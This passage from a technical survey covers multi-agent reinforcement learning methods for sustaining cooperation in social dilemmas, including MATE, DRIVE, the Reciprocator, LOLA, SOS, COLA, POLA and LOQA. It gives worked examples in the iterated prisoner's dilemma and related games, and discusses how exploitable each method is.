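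In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) seek an agent that cooperates with cooperators, avoids exploitation by defectors and gives everyone else a reason to cooperate. Summed rewards achieve only the first of these goals. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) instead build agents that start by cooperating but respond to exploitation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to incentivize other learning agents* that a shared reward also scales poorly to large populations, and that self-interested parties may refuse to adopt it.

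### Optimistic starting values

Another approach changes the learner's starting value estimates instead of the rewards. A Q-learner usually plays the action with the higher estimated value. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it played towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the starting estimates are too high, playing an action lowers its estimate until another action has a higher one, so the agent tries alternatives without random exploration.

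Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that, under certain conditions, this takes a pair of agents from always defecting to Pavlov, a strategy that repeats a move after a high reward and switches after a low one. In this game, that means cooperating if both players made the same move in the last round and defecting if they made different moves. The agents remember one round and learn in self-play, sharing one table of estimates.

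The payoffs depend on a cooperation incentive g, which Bertrand and colleagues set to 1.8 in their main experiments. Each agent gets 2g = 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one agent defects, it gets 2 + g = 3.8 and the other gets g = 1.8. With a discount factor of 0.6, permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 to each agent, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 9.

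The proof for agents that never explore requires them to begin by defecting in every state. Their starting estimate for cooperating must be between 5 and 6.5 after mutual defection, and between 6.5 and 9 after mutual cooperation. The starting estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must also exceed the one for defecting after mutual defection.

In one example, the starting estimates after mutual defection are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, they are 8.5 for defecting and 8 for cooperating. With a step size of 0.1, the agents pass through three phases.

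| Rounds | What both agents do | What happens to the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | Defect every time | Defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 to just below 6 |
| 18–21 | Alternate between cooperating and defecting | Defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8.5 to just below 8 |
| 22 onwards | Cooperate every time | Cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 8 towards 9 |

Cooperation then lasts only if defecting against Pavlov has no net benefit. A defector gains 3.8 − 3.6 = 0.2 once, then loses 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 in a round of mutual defection. In this mild dilemma, the discount factor must therefore exceed 0.2/1.6 = 0.125. With the payoffs of −1, −2, −3 and 0, or with those of Press and Dyson, the same ratio is 1. No discount factor below 1 is high enough, so the result does not carry over to either game.

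For each combination of step size and exploration rate (the probability of playing the action with the lower estimate), Bertrand and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times for 2,000 iterations. Smaller step sizes and less exploration made cooperation more likely. At an exploration rate of 0.2, no run reached cooperation, because Pavlov is no longer stable with so many random moves. But the time to reach cooperation is inversely proportional to the step size. In the example above, halving the step size lengthens the first phase from 17 rounds to 35. The theorem for agents that explore also counts the alternating pattern of the second phase as cooperation, although that pattern averages 2.8 per round instead of 3.6.

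Designers can't set a neural network's starting estimates directly, so Bertrand and colleagues first trained a network against a random player, which led it to defect. They then switched to self-play, and the network reached the Pavlov strategy after about 6,000 iterations.

The proof relies heavily on self-play. Because the agents share a table, they both switch to cooperation in the same round and get 3.6. An agent that switched alone would get 1.8, which makes it more likely to switch back. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

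A selfish co-player does limited damage if the agent keeps learning. Against a constant defector, cooperating once and then defecting is worth 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, less than the 5 from always defecting, so the agent returns to defection once its estimates have fallen. A frozen Pavlov policy is less safe because it tries cooperation again after every mutual defection, and so cooperates every other round against a constant defector. With the −1, −2, −3, 0 payoffs, it averages −2.5 per round and the defector averages −1. Compared with mutual defection, Pavlov loses half a point per round, while tit-for-tat loses only 1 point in total.

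### Agents that reward one another

Agents with different owners could agree to add to or subtract from each other's rewards. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, propose a protocol for this called MATE, short for Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange. All tokens have the same fixed value x. After every time step:

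1. Each agent computes r + γV(next state) − V(current state), a one-step estimate of its advantage. If the result is zero or more, the agent sends a token to all its neighbours as thanks.
2. Each neighbour adds x to its own reward and does the same calculation. It replies with +x if the result is zero or more, and with −x if not.
3. Each agent learns from its own reward, plus the largest token it received, plus the smallest reply it received.

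Taking the smallest reply means that a single harmed neighbour is enough to penalise an agent, however many others accept its thanks.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, work out how the tokens change the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperators gain 2x each, a lone defector loses x and the agent it exploits gains x. With x = 1, the agents learn from these payoffs:

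| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| Agent defects | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better against a cooperator and no worse against a defector. One point is the smallest token that achieves this here.

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times, for 5,000 epochs of ten episodes, or 7.5 million rounds in the IPD. In that game, agents trained with MATE cooperated as well as those trained with Foerster and colleagues' LOLA, which anticipates a co-player's next update, or Yang and colleagues' LIO, in which agents learn how much reward to give each other. In the Coin Game with two or four agents, MATE had the highest total reward and the largest share of coins taken by the agent of the matching colour.

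MATE was also tested in Harvest, a game in which apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby and stop growing back once all are gone. With six agents, most methods did about equally well. With twelve, the other methods improved at first and then got worse as agents began to attack each other, while MATE kept its gains. The advantage estimate in step 1 was essential, since a version that instead compared each reward with the agent's past average ended up in mutual defection in the IPD.

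Phan and colleagues tested what happens when one agent breaks the protocol by ignoring it completely, sending no thanks, or ignoring the replies to its thanks. In the four-agent Coin Game, each deviation lowered the group's total reward, and ignoring the protocol completely harmed cooperation most. The groups still did better than naive learners. In Harvest with twelve agents, one deviator made no noticeable difference. These results are for the whole group, so they do not show whether the deviator benefited.

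The formulas suggest that a selfish agent could exploit a MATE agent. Tokens change only the rewards agents learn from, so a selfish agent can keep its real payoffs and ignore every penalty. If it sends no tokens, the MATE agent learns only from its own payoffs and soon defects too. But the selfish agent can defect in every round and still send thanks whenever the other cooperates. With x = 2, the MATE agent then learns from −3 + 2 = −1 when it cooperates and from −2 when it defects, so it learns to cooperate even though its real payoff is −3 per round. Sending thanks doesn't reduce the selfish agent's reward, because MATE doesn't deduct tokens from the sender.

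Similarly, when Phan and colleagues raised the token value x above 1 in the four-agent Coin Game, a single agent often "bribed" the others to move away and collected the coins alone. Smaller tokens made the agents behave more like naive learners.

A fixed token also stops working if the scale of the rewards changes. If all the payoffs grow tenfold, x must too. Altmann and colleagues found that MATE and LIO sustained cooperation in the IPD while rewards were constant, but that cooperation declined as the rewards drifted. In their alternative, DRIVE, agents exchange reward differences instead of tokens. An agent whose advantage estimate is zero or more sends its current reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reward it was sent. The sender adds the reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts the reply from its own. If a lone defector reports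 0 and its victim has been averaging −3, the reply is −3, so the defector learns from −3 and the victim from 0. DRIVE was about as cooperative as MATE under constant rewards and largely kept its performance when the rewards changed.

DRIVE also depends on honest participation. In an example by Altmann and colleagues, a defector that sends no request keeps its payoff of 0, although they argue that it gains no stable advantage because it forgoes the benefits of the exchange. A defector that sends requests but ignores the replies could do more damage, because its victim would keep learning from 0, the best payoff in the game, while actually getting −3. In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai adapt MATE's tokens in another way, by letting agents share signals of their own improvement and punish themselves when outcomes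 are unequal, but a selfish agent has little reason to do either.

### Rewarding an agent for returning influence

The Reciprocator, which Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) introduced in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, needs no agreement with the co-player, because it changes only its own reward. It first measures how much one agent's action influences another's expected return:

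influence of i on j = Q_j(actual actions) − average of Q_j over the actions i might have taken

The Reciprocator keeps a running balance with each co-player. After every step, it adds the co-player's influence on itself and subtracts its own influence on the co-player. It then receives an extra reward:

reciprocal reward = previous balance × its current influence on the co-player

Suppose both agents have been cooperating half the time and only immediate payoffs count. Cooperating then has an influence of +1 on the other agent, and defecting has an influence of −1. If the Reciprocator cooperates while the co-player defects, the balance falls from 0 to −2. In the next round, the Reciprocator earns an extra 2 for defecting and loses 2 for cooperating. If it defects while the co-player cooperates, the balance returns to 0 and the punishment ends. If the balance had been 0 before that exchange,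 it would rise to +2, and the Reciprocator would earn the bonus for cooperating instead. Zhou and colleagues multiply this extra reward by 5 in the IPD, so it easily outweighs the one point an agent loses by cooperating.

The agents learned against each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with returns computed exactly. The co-players included LOLA and M-FOS, which learns from repeated training runs how to influence another learner. Scores are averages per round.

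| Co-player | Reciprocator | Co-player, against the Reciprocator | Naive learner, against the same co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 |

Against the Reciprocator, M-FOS scores 0.02 more than it would under mutual cooperation. The Reciprocator scores 0.06 less, but it does no better against a copy of itself, so little of that loss is due to exploitation. A naive learner loses far more to M-FOS, which scores −0.65 against it. M-FOS also had the unusual advantage of drawing on thousands of parallel training runs against its co-players.

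In the Coin Game, Zhou and colleagues paired the Reciprocator with a naive learner. The naive learner took a growing share of coins of its own colour, and both agents ended up with positive rewards. M-FOS mostly reached the coins first, which kept the naive learner from learning. The Reciprocator also needed only a fraction of M-FOS's samples, though one "episode" in these experiments is a batch of 2,048 games of 32 steps, or 65,536 steps.

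Two Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32 steps, while Foerster and colleagues reported about 2 for LOLA when it had to infer the co-player's policy. One could object that two agents with the extra reward are no longer playing the same dilemma. Zhou and colleagues reply that the reward encourages influence rather than cooperation as such. The games against naive learners are better evidence because only one side has the extra reward.

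The method has a weakness when agents learn from sampled rounds. Once a naive co-player cooperates predictably, its actions no longer differ from its average behaviour, so its measured influence drops to zero. The Reciprocator then learns mainly from its own payoff and begins to defect. The co-player responds by defecting more often, its influence becomes measurable again, and cooperation resumes. This cycle can repeat. The same reasoning suggests that a Reciprocator facing a constant defector would learn much like a naive agent and defect, which would protect it from exploitation.

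Zhou and colleagues did not run a full tournament in the Coin Game or train an exploiter there. A 2026 tournament, covered later, adds to the evidence. The Reciprocator also must observe the full state and every agent's actions and rewards, which the agents' owners may not want to reveal.

### Whether the quickest methods are the easiest to exploit

The methods differ most in how much they demand of the other agents.

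| Method | What the other agents must do | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | Learn from the sum as well | Keeps cooperating |
| Optimistic Q-learning | Share the same estimates, for the proof to hold | Returns to defection if it keeps learning |
| MATE and DRIVE | Exchange honest messages and learn from the adjusted rewards | Defects if no messages arrive, but false ones can keep it cooperating |
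| Reciprocator | Nothing, apart from revealing actions and rewards | Probably learns to defect |

The studies measure speed in different units, from exact gradient updates to batches of thousands of games, so their results can't be used to rank all the methods. Summed rewards fit the claim that quick cooperation is easy to exploit. An agent trained on them learns to cooperate quickly because it stops putting its own payoff first, but this also removes its reason to defend itself. MATE and DRIVE carry a similar risk, since messages can make a bad outcome look good to the agent that suffers it.

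Optimistic Q-learning is a partial exception. In the worked example, it reaches cooperation within 22 rounds, yet it still learns from its own payoffs and can go back to defecting. But it is a naive learner, so a patient extortioner could lead it to accept poor terms. The Reciprocator is a better counterexample because it learned from fewer samples than M-FOS and lost very little when playing against M-FOS.

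In other games, unconditional goodwill benefits the agent that shows it. In a Stag Hunt, two agents do best if both hunt a stag, but each can forage alone for a safe, smaller reward. Suppose each agent earns 2 if both hunt, 1 if it forages and −2 if it hunts alone. A selfish agent hunts only if it believes the other will hunt with probability at least 3/4. For a prosocial agent with w = 1/2, the threshold falls to 3/8. The prosocial agent still risks hunting alone, but once it hunts regularly, a selfish co-player also does better by hunting, which earns it 2 instead of 1.

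Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that if either agent in a two-player Stag Hunt is prosocial enough, learning leads both to hunt. In their simulations with policy gradients, making one agent of a pair prosocial worked almost as well as making both so, though neither guaranteed success. In groups of five, one prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could make a large difference, but even several sometimes failed to help when every agent interacted with every other or when the group's success depended on whoever made the least effort.

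## Anticipating the other agent's next learning step

Foerster and colleagues first described Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) in 2017. LOLA changes an agent's update rule but still has the agent maximise its own payoff, unlike methods that change the reward. Before each update, a LOLA agent predicts what its co-player is about to learn, then adjusts its own policy to steer that learning in its favour. LOLA is the earliest form of opponent shaping, which means choosing one's own behaviour to influence what a co-player learns.

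### The look-ahead objective

Let V₁ and V₂ be the expected returns of the agent and the co-player. Both depend on the agent's parameters θ₁ and the co-player's parameters θ₂. A naive learner follows the gradient of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise the return it will get after the co-player's next update:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

It assumes that the co-player is a naive learner with step size h, so that

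Δθ₂ = h ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the co-player's parameters. If the update is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The added term multiplies the co-player's predicted change by the value of that change to the agent. The agent's parameters affect both factors. Foerster and colleagues differentiated only the first, Δθ₂, because they were interested in shaping the direction of the co-player's learning. The LOLA gradient is then

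∇₁V₁ + h (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

The cross-derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how much a change in the agent's policy changes the co-player's incentives. A LOLA agent will therefore accept a lower payoff now if what the co-player learns as a result benefits the agent by more than the payoff it gave up.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the added term is zero. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and the co-player with probability q. Then

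V₁ = −2 + 2q − p

V₂ = −2 + 2p − q

The slope of V₂ in q is −1 whatever the value of p, so the agent can't change the co-player's incentive to defect. LOLA reduces to naive learning here, and both agents learn to defect. LOLA can change the outcome only when policies respond to past moves.

### What the extra term does in the two-parameter model

In the two-parameter model of the IPD, the agent returns cooperation with probability a and the co-player cooperates with probability y. The co-player's gradient is 2a − 1, so its derivative with respect to a is 2. Each unit of y is worth 2 − a to the agent. A LOLA agent therefore changes a at the rate

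−y + 2h(2 − a)

At a = 0.2 and y = 0.5, the naive gradient is −0.5. With h = 0.5, the extra term adds 1.8, so the LOLA gradient is +1.3 and the agent becomes more willing to reciprocate. The table shows this agent learning against a naive co-player. As before, each moves by a tenth of its gradient.

| Update | a | y | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −1.10 | −2.30 |
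| 3 | 0.57 | 0.40 | −1.43 | −1.95 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.50 | −1.42 | −1.66 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.74 | −1.26 | −1.26 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The agent's payoff falls at first, while *a* is rising and the co-player has not yet begun to cooperate more. Both agents reach full cooperation at the twelfth update. Two naive learners starting from the same point would end in mutual defection.

This good result depends on h. The next table gives the long-run outcome from the same start for four values.

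| h | a | y | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Circles around 0.5 | Circles around 0.3 | About −1.55 | About −2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −1.10 | −2.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.00 | −0.57 | −1.86 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The agent gets its worst result when h is 0.1, the co-player's true step size, because the co-player keeps learning for many updates and forecasting only the next one underestimates the agent's influence. A larger h partly corrects for this. At h = 0.35, a settles just above 1/2, the value at which the co-player would stop cooperating, so the agent ends up close to extortion.

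At h = 0.5, the agent reciprocates fully, though it would earn more by extorting. It does so because its forecast is mistaken: once y has reached 1, the co-player can't cooperate any more, but the formula still includes a benefit from pushing y higher. Fairness in this model is therefore a side effect of the approximation.

Differentiating the factor that Foerster and colleagues treated as constant changes the gradient to −y + h(5 − 4a). With h = 0.5 and y = 1, a then settles at 0.75, which gives the agent −0.75 and the co-player −1.5. Later work mostly uses this gradient, so results reported for "LOLA" do not always come from the same algorithm.

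### The original experiments

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA in the IPD using exact gradients and policies that remember one round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, and pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. The reported probability of playing tit-for-tat was 81.0% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learning. The 20.8% is hard to reconcile with the naive learners' average reward, which would have been about −1.8 if a fifth of the pairs had ended in mutual tit-for-tat and the rest in mutual defection. The percentage seems to be a looser measure of how much a policy resembles tit-for-tat, so the average reward is the safer guide.

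Lee and colleagues reproduced the payoff result in 2026 by reimplementing exact LOLA with the original payoffs. They got −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

When no formula for the returns exists, the agent must estimate the cross-derivative from play. Foerster and colleagues showed that it equals an average over episodes:

∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[ R₂ ∇₁ log π₁ (∇₂ log π₂)ᵀ ]

Here R₂ is the co-player's return in an episode, and log π₁ and log π₂ are the log-probabilities of the two agents' moves in it. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because it multiplies three random quantities. With this version, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 in the IPD, and their results varied more between runs. To use the formula, a LOLA agent needs the co-player's rewards and its policy parameters, or at least a model of its policy fitted to its observed moves.

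In the Coin Game, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its moves. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that bugs in the original game code make these results irreproducible. One bug always gave the coin to the red agent when both agents reached it at the same time.

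LOLA also played in a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms, including ordinary Q-learning. It had the highest average return in the IPD but finished near the middle in matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

### Whether other agents can exploit LOLA

To test whether LOLA can be exploited, Foerster and colleagues built second-order LOLA, which predicts the update of a LOLA agent instead of a naive one. They paired naive, LOLA and second-order LOLA learners with one another in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients.

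| Agent | Co-player | Agent's average | Co-player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | Naive | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

An agent choosing between naive learning and LOLA does better with LOLA, whichever of the two its co-player uses. LOLA raises its average reward per round from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. A naive learner paired with a LOLA agent gets less than its partner, but still gets 0.45 more per round than under mutual defection. Switching from LOLA to the second-order version doesn't help against either co-player. Against a LOLA agent, it lowers the switching agent's reward by 0.13 per round and its partner's by 0.10.

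Foerster and colleagues concluded that two LOLA agents may form a stable pair among local, gradient-based learners. Second-order LOLA fits that restriction, since it takes a small step from its current policy in whichever direction looks best after one more update. Other exploiters could search over very different policies, or accept losses for many updates to steer LOLA towards a policy they can exploit. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged this gap, and noted that since LOLA exploits naive learners, something should be able to exploit LOLA unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium.

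Five years later, *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) produced such an exploiter, M-FOS, by training it over many complete learning runs against LOLA. M-FOS averaged −0.73 per round and LOLA averaged −2.09. LOLA did worse than the −1 it would have received from mutual cooperation, and worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. LOLA is probably vulnerable partly because it predicts that its co-player will respond to incentives as a naive learner would, and an exploiter can deviate from that prediction whenever doing so increases its reward.

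An agent's owner may also gain an edge by choosing a different h. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) studied owners who each submit a learner to play a single round of Chicken. In this game, each of two drivers wants to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Among learners with assumed step sizes of 1, 3, 10 and 30, the one that used 3 took advantage of those that used smaller or larger values. The effect was much weaker in the prisoner's dilemma. Still, when an algorithm's success depends on a private setting, each owner has a reason to tune that setting against the others.

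### Stable points that LOLA abandons

LOLA can also harm both agents when neither is trying to exploit the other. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, demonstrated this with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem bicycle. They pedal with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each wants to pedal forwards, but they waste effort when their forces don't cancel. Their losses, which they try to make small, are

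rider 1: (x + y)² − 2x

rider 2: (x + y)² − 2y

Naive learners stop at any point where x + y = 1. These points are stable fixed points, where each agent's own gradient is zero and small disturbances do not grow. If the agents share the effort equally, each has a loss of 0.

Two LOLA riders move away from x + y = 1 because each calculates that if it pedals a little harder, the other will respond by easing off. Both therefore pedal harder, and neither eases off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. With a step size of 0.1, the riders settle at x + y = 4/3, where riders who pedal equally each have a loss of 4/9. At every point where LOLA can settle in this game, both riders are worse off than two naive learners would be.

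An older method, LookAhead, avoids the problem. It also predicts the co-player's next update, but does not try to influence it. Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead converges to stable fixed points if it starts close to them and the step size is small enough. But trying to influence the co-player also causes cooperation, and without it LookAhead agents mostly defected in the IPD.

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) combines the two. Its update is the LookAhead update plus p times LOLA's shaping term, with p between 0 and 1. At every update, two rules limit p:

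1. If the shaping term pulls against the LookAhead direction, SOS reduces p until the combined step still makes progress in that direction.
2. If the naive gradients have become very small, which suggests that a fixed point is near, SOS caps p at the square of their length.

The first rule ensures that SOS can converge only to fixed points of the game. The second gives it LookAhead's guarantee of local convergence. Over 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS reduced p as needed and its losses averaged 0, while LOLA's averaged 4/9. In the IPD, SOS and LOLA had almost the same results, with most runs ending in tit-for-tat.

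These guarantees concern stability, but a stable outcome can be a bad one, and mutual defection is also a fixed point of the IPD. The second rule switches off shaping near such a point, which could trap the agents there. Letcher and colleagues set this rule's threshold low in the IPD to avoid poor fixed points. SOS removes one way in which LOLA harms both agents, but the proofs do not guarantee that it will find cooperation, and they do not cover deliberate exploitation.

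### Two agents that each expect a naive learner

When two LOLA agents meet, both predict the wrong update. In the two-parameter model, a LOLA co-player changes y at the rate

2a − 1 − 2hy

The new term, −2hy, holds back the co-player's cooperation, because the co-player expects a naive agent to reciprocate less as y rises. With h = 0.35 on both sides, the pair settles at a = 0.80 and y = 0.84, where the agent gets −0.98 and the co-player −1.50. By holding back, the co-player does better than a naive learner, which gets −1.86 against the same agent. At this resting point, the agent still expects y to rise by 0.21 at the next update and the co-player still expects a to fall by 0.30, but both values stay where they are.

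Higher-order versions of LOLA are meant to correct the error. Second-order LOLA models the other agent as a LOLA agent, third-order LOLA models it as a second-order agent, and so on. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) proved that when this sequence converges under mild conditions, its limit is a pair of update rules that predict each other correctly, but showed that the sequence may not converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1 and both riders starting at rest, the step is 2 under naive learning, 6 under LOLA, 14 under second-order LOLA and 30 under third-order LOLA, with each additional order roughly doubling it.

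Their alternative, Consistent LOLA (COLA), looks for the limit directly. It requires two update rules f₁ and f₂ that satisfy

f₁ = h ∇₁[ V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) ]

f₂ = h ∇₂[ V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂) ]

Each agent's update is then the best small step given the update the other will actually make. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ as neural networks, samples many pairs of policies, and trains the networks to reduce the difference between the two sides of these equations. This requires only second derivatives, whereas each higher order of LOLA requires derivatives one order higher.

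Willi and colleagues disproved researchers' suspicion that inconsistent predictions caused LOLA's arrogance. In the tandem game, no pair of consistent linear update rules preserves more than one of the stable fixed points, and with a step size of 1 there is a consistent pair that preserves none. Agents that predict each other perfectly can therefore still push each other into a worse outcome.

Consistency did help at large step sizes. COLA converged in several games where LOLA and higher-order LOLA diverged. In a simplified Ultimatum game, the proposer could split 10 dollars either equally or 8 to 2, and the other player could reject only the unequal split. COLA was the only method that consistently ended with equal splits at a high assumed step size, but every method ended with the unequal split at a low one.

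Results in the IPD depended on step size in the same way. With an assumed step of 0.03, all the methods ended in mutual defection. With a step of 1, COLA agents came close to the best total payoff with a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat. But the networks solved the consistency equations poorly in this game, leaving an error of about 1 compared with practically zero in the tandem game, so one can't confidently credit consistency for the cooperation. Both agents also used rules trained together as a pair, so these experiments don't show what happens when a selfish agent uses a different rule.

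In the game of Chicken, the outcome depended on a mathematical shortcut that most users would consider harmless. At high assumed step sizes, two agents using the Taylor approximation of LOLA crashed, as did two SOS agents, while two LOLA agents that differentiated the look-ahead objective exactly both swerved. Willi and colleagues found this difference in no other game they tried.

According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, refinements of LOLA such as SOS and COLA still assume that the agent knows its co-player's learning rule, rely on noisy higher-order derivatives, and consider only the immediate effect on the co-player's learning.

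### When the same behaviour has different parameters

A gradient depends on how a policy is parameterized as well as on the policy itself. Suppose the agent in the two-parameter model has h = 0.35 and represents the co-player's cooperation rate as y = 1.2z, with z as the parameter. The slope of V₂ in z is 1.2 times its slope in y, and each unit of z moves y by 1.2. The predicted change in y is therefore 1.44 times as large as it would be with y as the parameter, as if h were 0.504. This is enough to move the agent from near-extortion to full reciprocity, although replacing y with 1.2z changes neither the game nor the policies themselves.

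The problem is worse when the agent has to model its co-player. Many parameter settings give a neural network the same behaviour, so the agent can't tell from the co-player's moves which setting the co-player has. The LOLA update then depends on an arbitrary choice among those settings.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the effect in the IPD with policies that depend only on the last round. They trained LOLA in three ways: with one parameter for each possible result of that round, with the same parameters mixed by an invertible matrix, and with neural networks. All three parameterizations can represent the same policies. The table shows the average probability of cooperating after training, over 20 runs, for payoffs equivalent to the usual −1, −2, −3 and 0. The column headings list the agent's own last move first.

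| Method and parameters | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, one per result | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, mixed | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| POLA, one per result | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, mixed | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

LOLA learned perfect tit-for-tat when its policy had one parameter for each outcome of the previous round. When the parameters were mixed, so that responses to different outcomes shared parameters, it defected after mutual cooperation and cooperated only after a round in which it had cooperated and the co-player had defected. With neural network policies, it mostly failed to sustain cooperation.

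The other rows belong to their remedy, Proximal LOLA (POLA). Instead of taking a step of fixed size in the parameters, POLA looks for the new policy that maximises

V₁(new policy, co-player's predicted policy) − β × distance(old policy, new policy)

The distance compares the probabilities the two policies give to each action, so it depends only on behaviour. POLA predicts the co-player's response by solving the same kind of problem from the co-player's side. Zhao and colleagues proved that if each problem has a single best solution, two agents that behave alike before the update also behave alike after it, even if their policies are parameterised differently. POLA reduces to LOLA if both objectives are replaced with linear approximations and distance is measured between parameters instead.

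Solving these problems exactly is rarely feasible, so POLA approximates them with many gradient steps. This explains why its rows in the table are similar but not identical. The POLA agents with neural networks still cooperated 45% of the time after a co-player defected against them, which makes them more forgiving than tit-for-tat and probably easier to exploit.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a version that learns from sampled play, using recurrent networks that see the whole history of the game. In the IPD, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other, while LOLA agents often learned to defect. In a corrected Coin Game, POLA agents scored close to the cooperative maximum of 1/3 of a point per step. They did almost as well when they had to infer the co-player's policy. Against a fixed defector, the trained POLA agents defected in the IPD and competed for every coin in the Coin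 Game, so they lost little compared with mutual defection.

This reliability requires much more computation. In the full-history IPD, a single POLA update consisted of 200 steps, each using three batches of 2,000 simulated games of 50 rounds. The total was 60 million simulated rounds, compared with 200,000 for a LOLA update. Agents that had to model their co-player also played 400,000 real games between updates. A Coin Game run took about a day on one graphics processor. POLA is faster than LOLA only in the sense that more of its runs end in cooperation. It would be a poor choice where each interaction takes a lot of time or resources.

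A test against a constant defector also provides little evidence about skilled exploitation. Lee and colleagues provide some further evidence from a tournament with Press and Dyson's payoffs, where each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. They built a version of POLA that has one-round memory and models its co-player. Each pair of agents played 50 matches of 20 rounds, with updates between matches. Against M-FOS, this version averaged 1.36 and M-FOS averaged 1.43. Neither did much better than mutual defection, so M-FOS gained little at POLA's expense, but Lee and colleagues had trained M-FOS against naive learners, not POLA.

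Against a naive learner, the same version of POLA averaged 3.75, more than mutual cooperation yields, and left its co-player with 1.26, a clear case of extortion. Against a copy of itself, it scored among the lowest of the methods compared, well below LOLA with a modelled co-player. In fifty updates, it learned to exploit a learner that follows incentives but did not establish cooperation with an equally capable partner.

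## Cheaper updates that use estimates of the other agent's values

Most of POLA's computation goes into simulating what the co-player will learn next. An agent can skip that step by predicting the co-player's actions from how much the co-player stands to gain by each one. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) introduced an algorithm based on this idea, called Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness. Advantage Alignment, published later the same year, implements the idea with a small change to an ordinary policy gradient.

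### Influencing actions through their values

LOQA assumes that the co-player picks its actions by a softmax over its action values Q₂:

π₂(u | s) = exp Q₂(s, u) / (sum of exp Q₂(s, u′) over all actions u′)

The other agent is more likely to choose actions with higher values, but every action has some probability. These values depend on how the agent will respond to each action, so the agent can raise or lower them by changing its own policy.

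In the two-parameter model of the IPD, a co-player that cooperates loses 1 point now and gains 2a points on average in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.96, cooperating is worth 1.92a − 1 more than defecting. Under the softmax assumption, the co-player cooperates with probability 0.27 when a = 0, 0.49 when a = 1/2 and 0.72 when a = 1. An agent that takes this into account can find a reason to reciprocate without calculating a learning step.

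LOQA has no assumed step size like LOLA's h, but the scale of the rewards plays a similar role. If all payoffs were ten times larger, the same formula would predict almost no cooperation at a = 0 and almost certain cooperation at a = 1.

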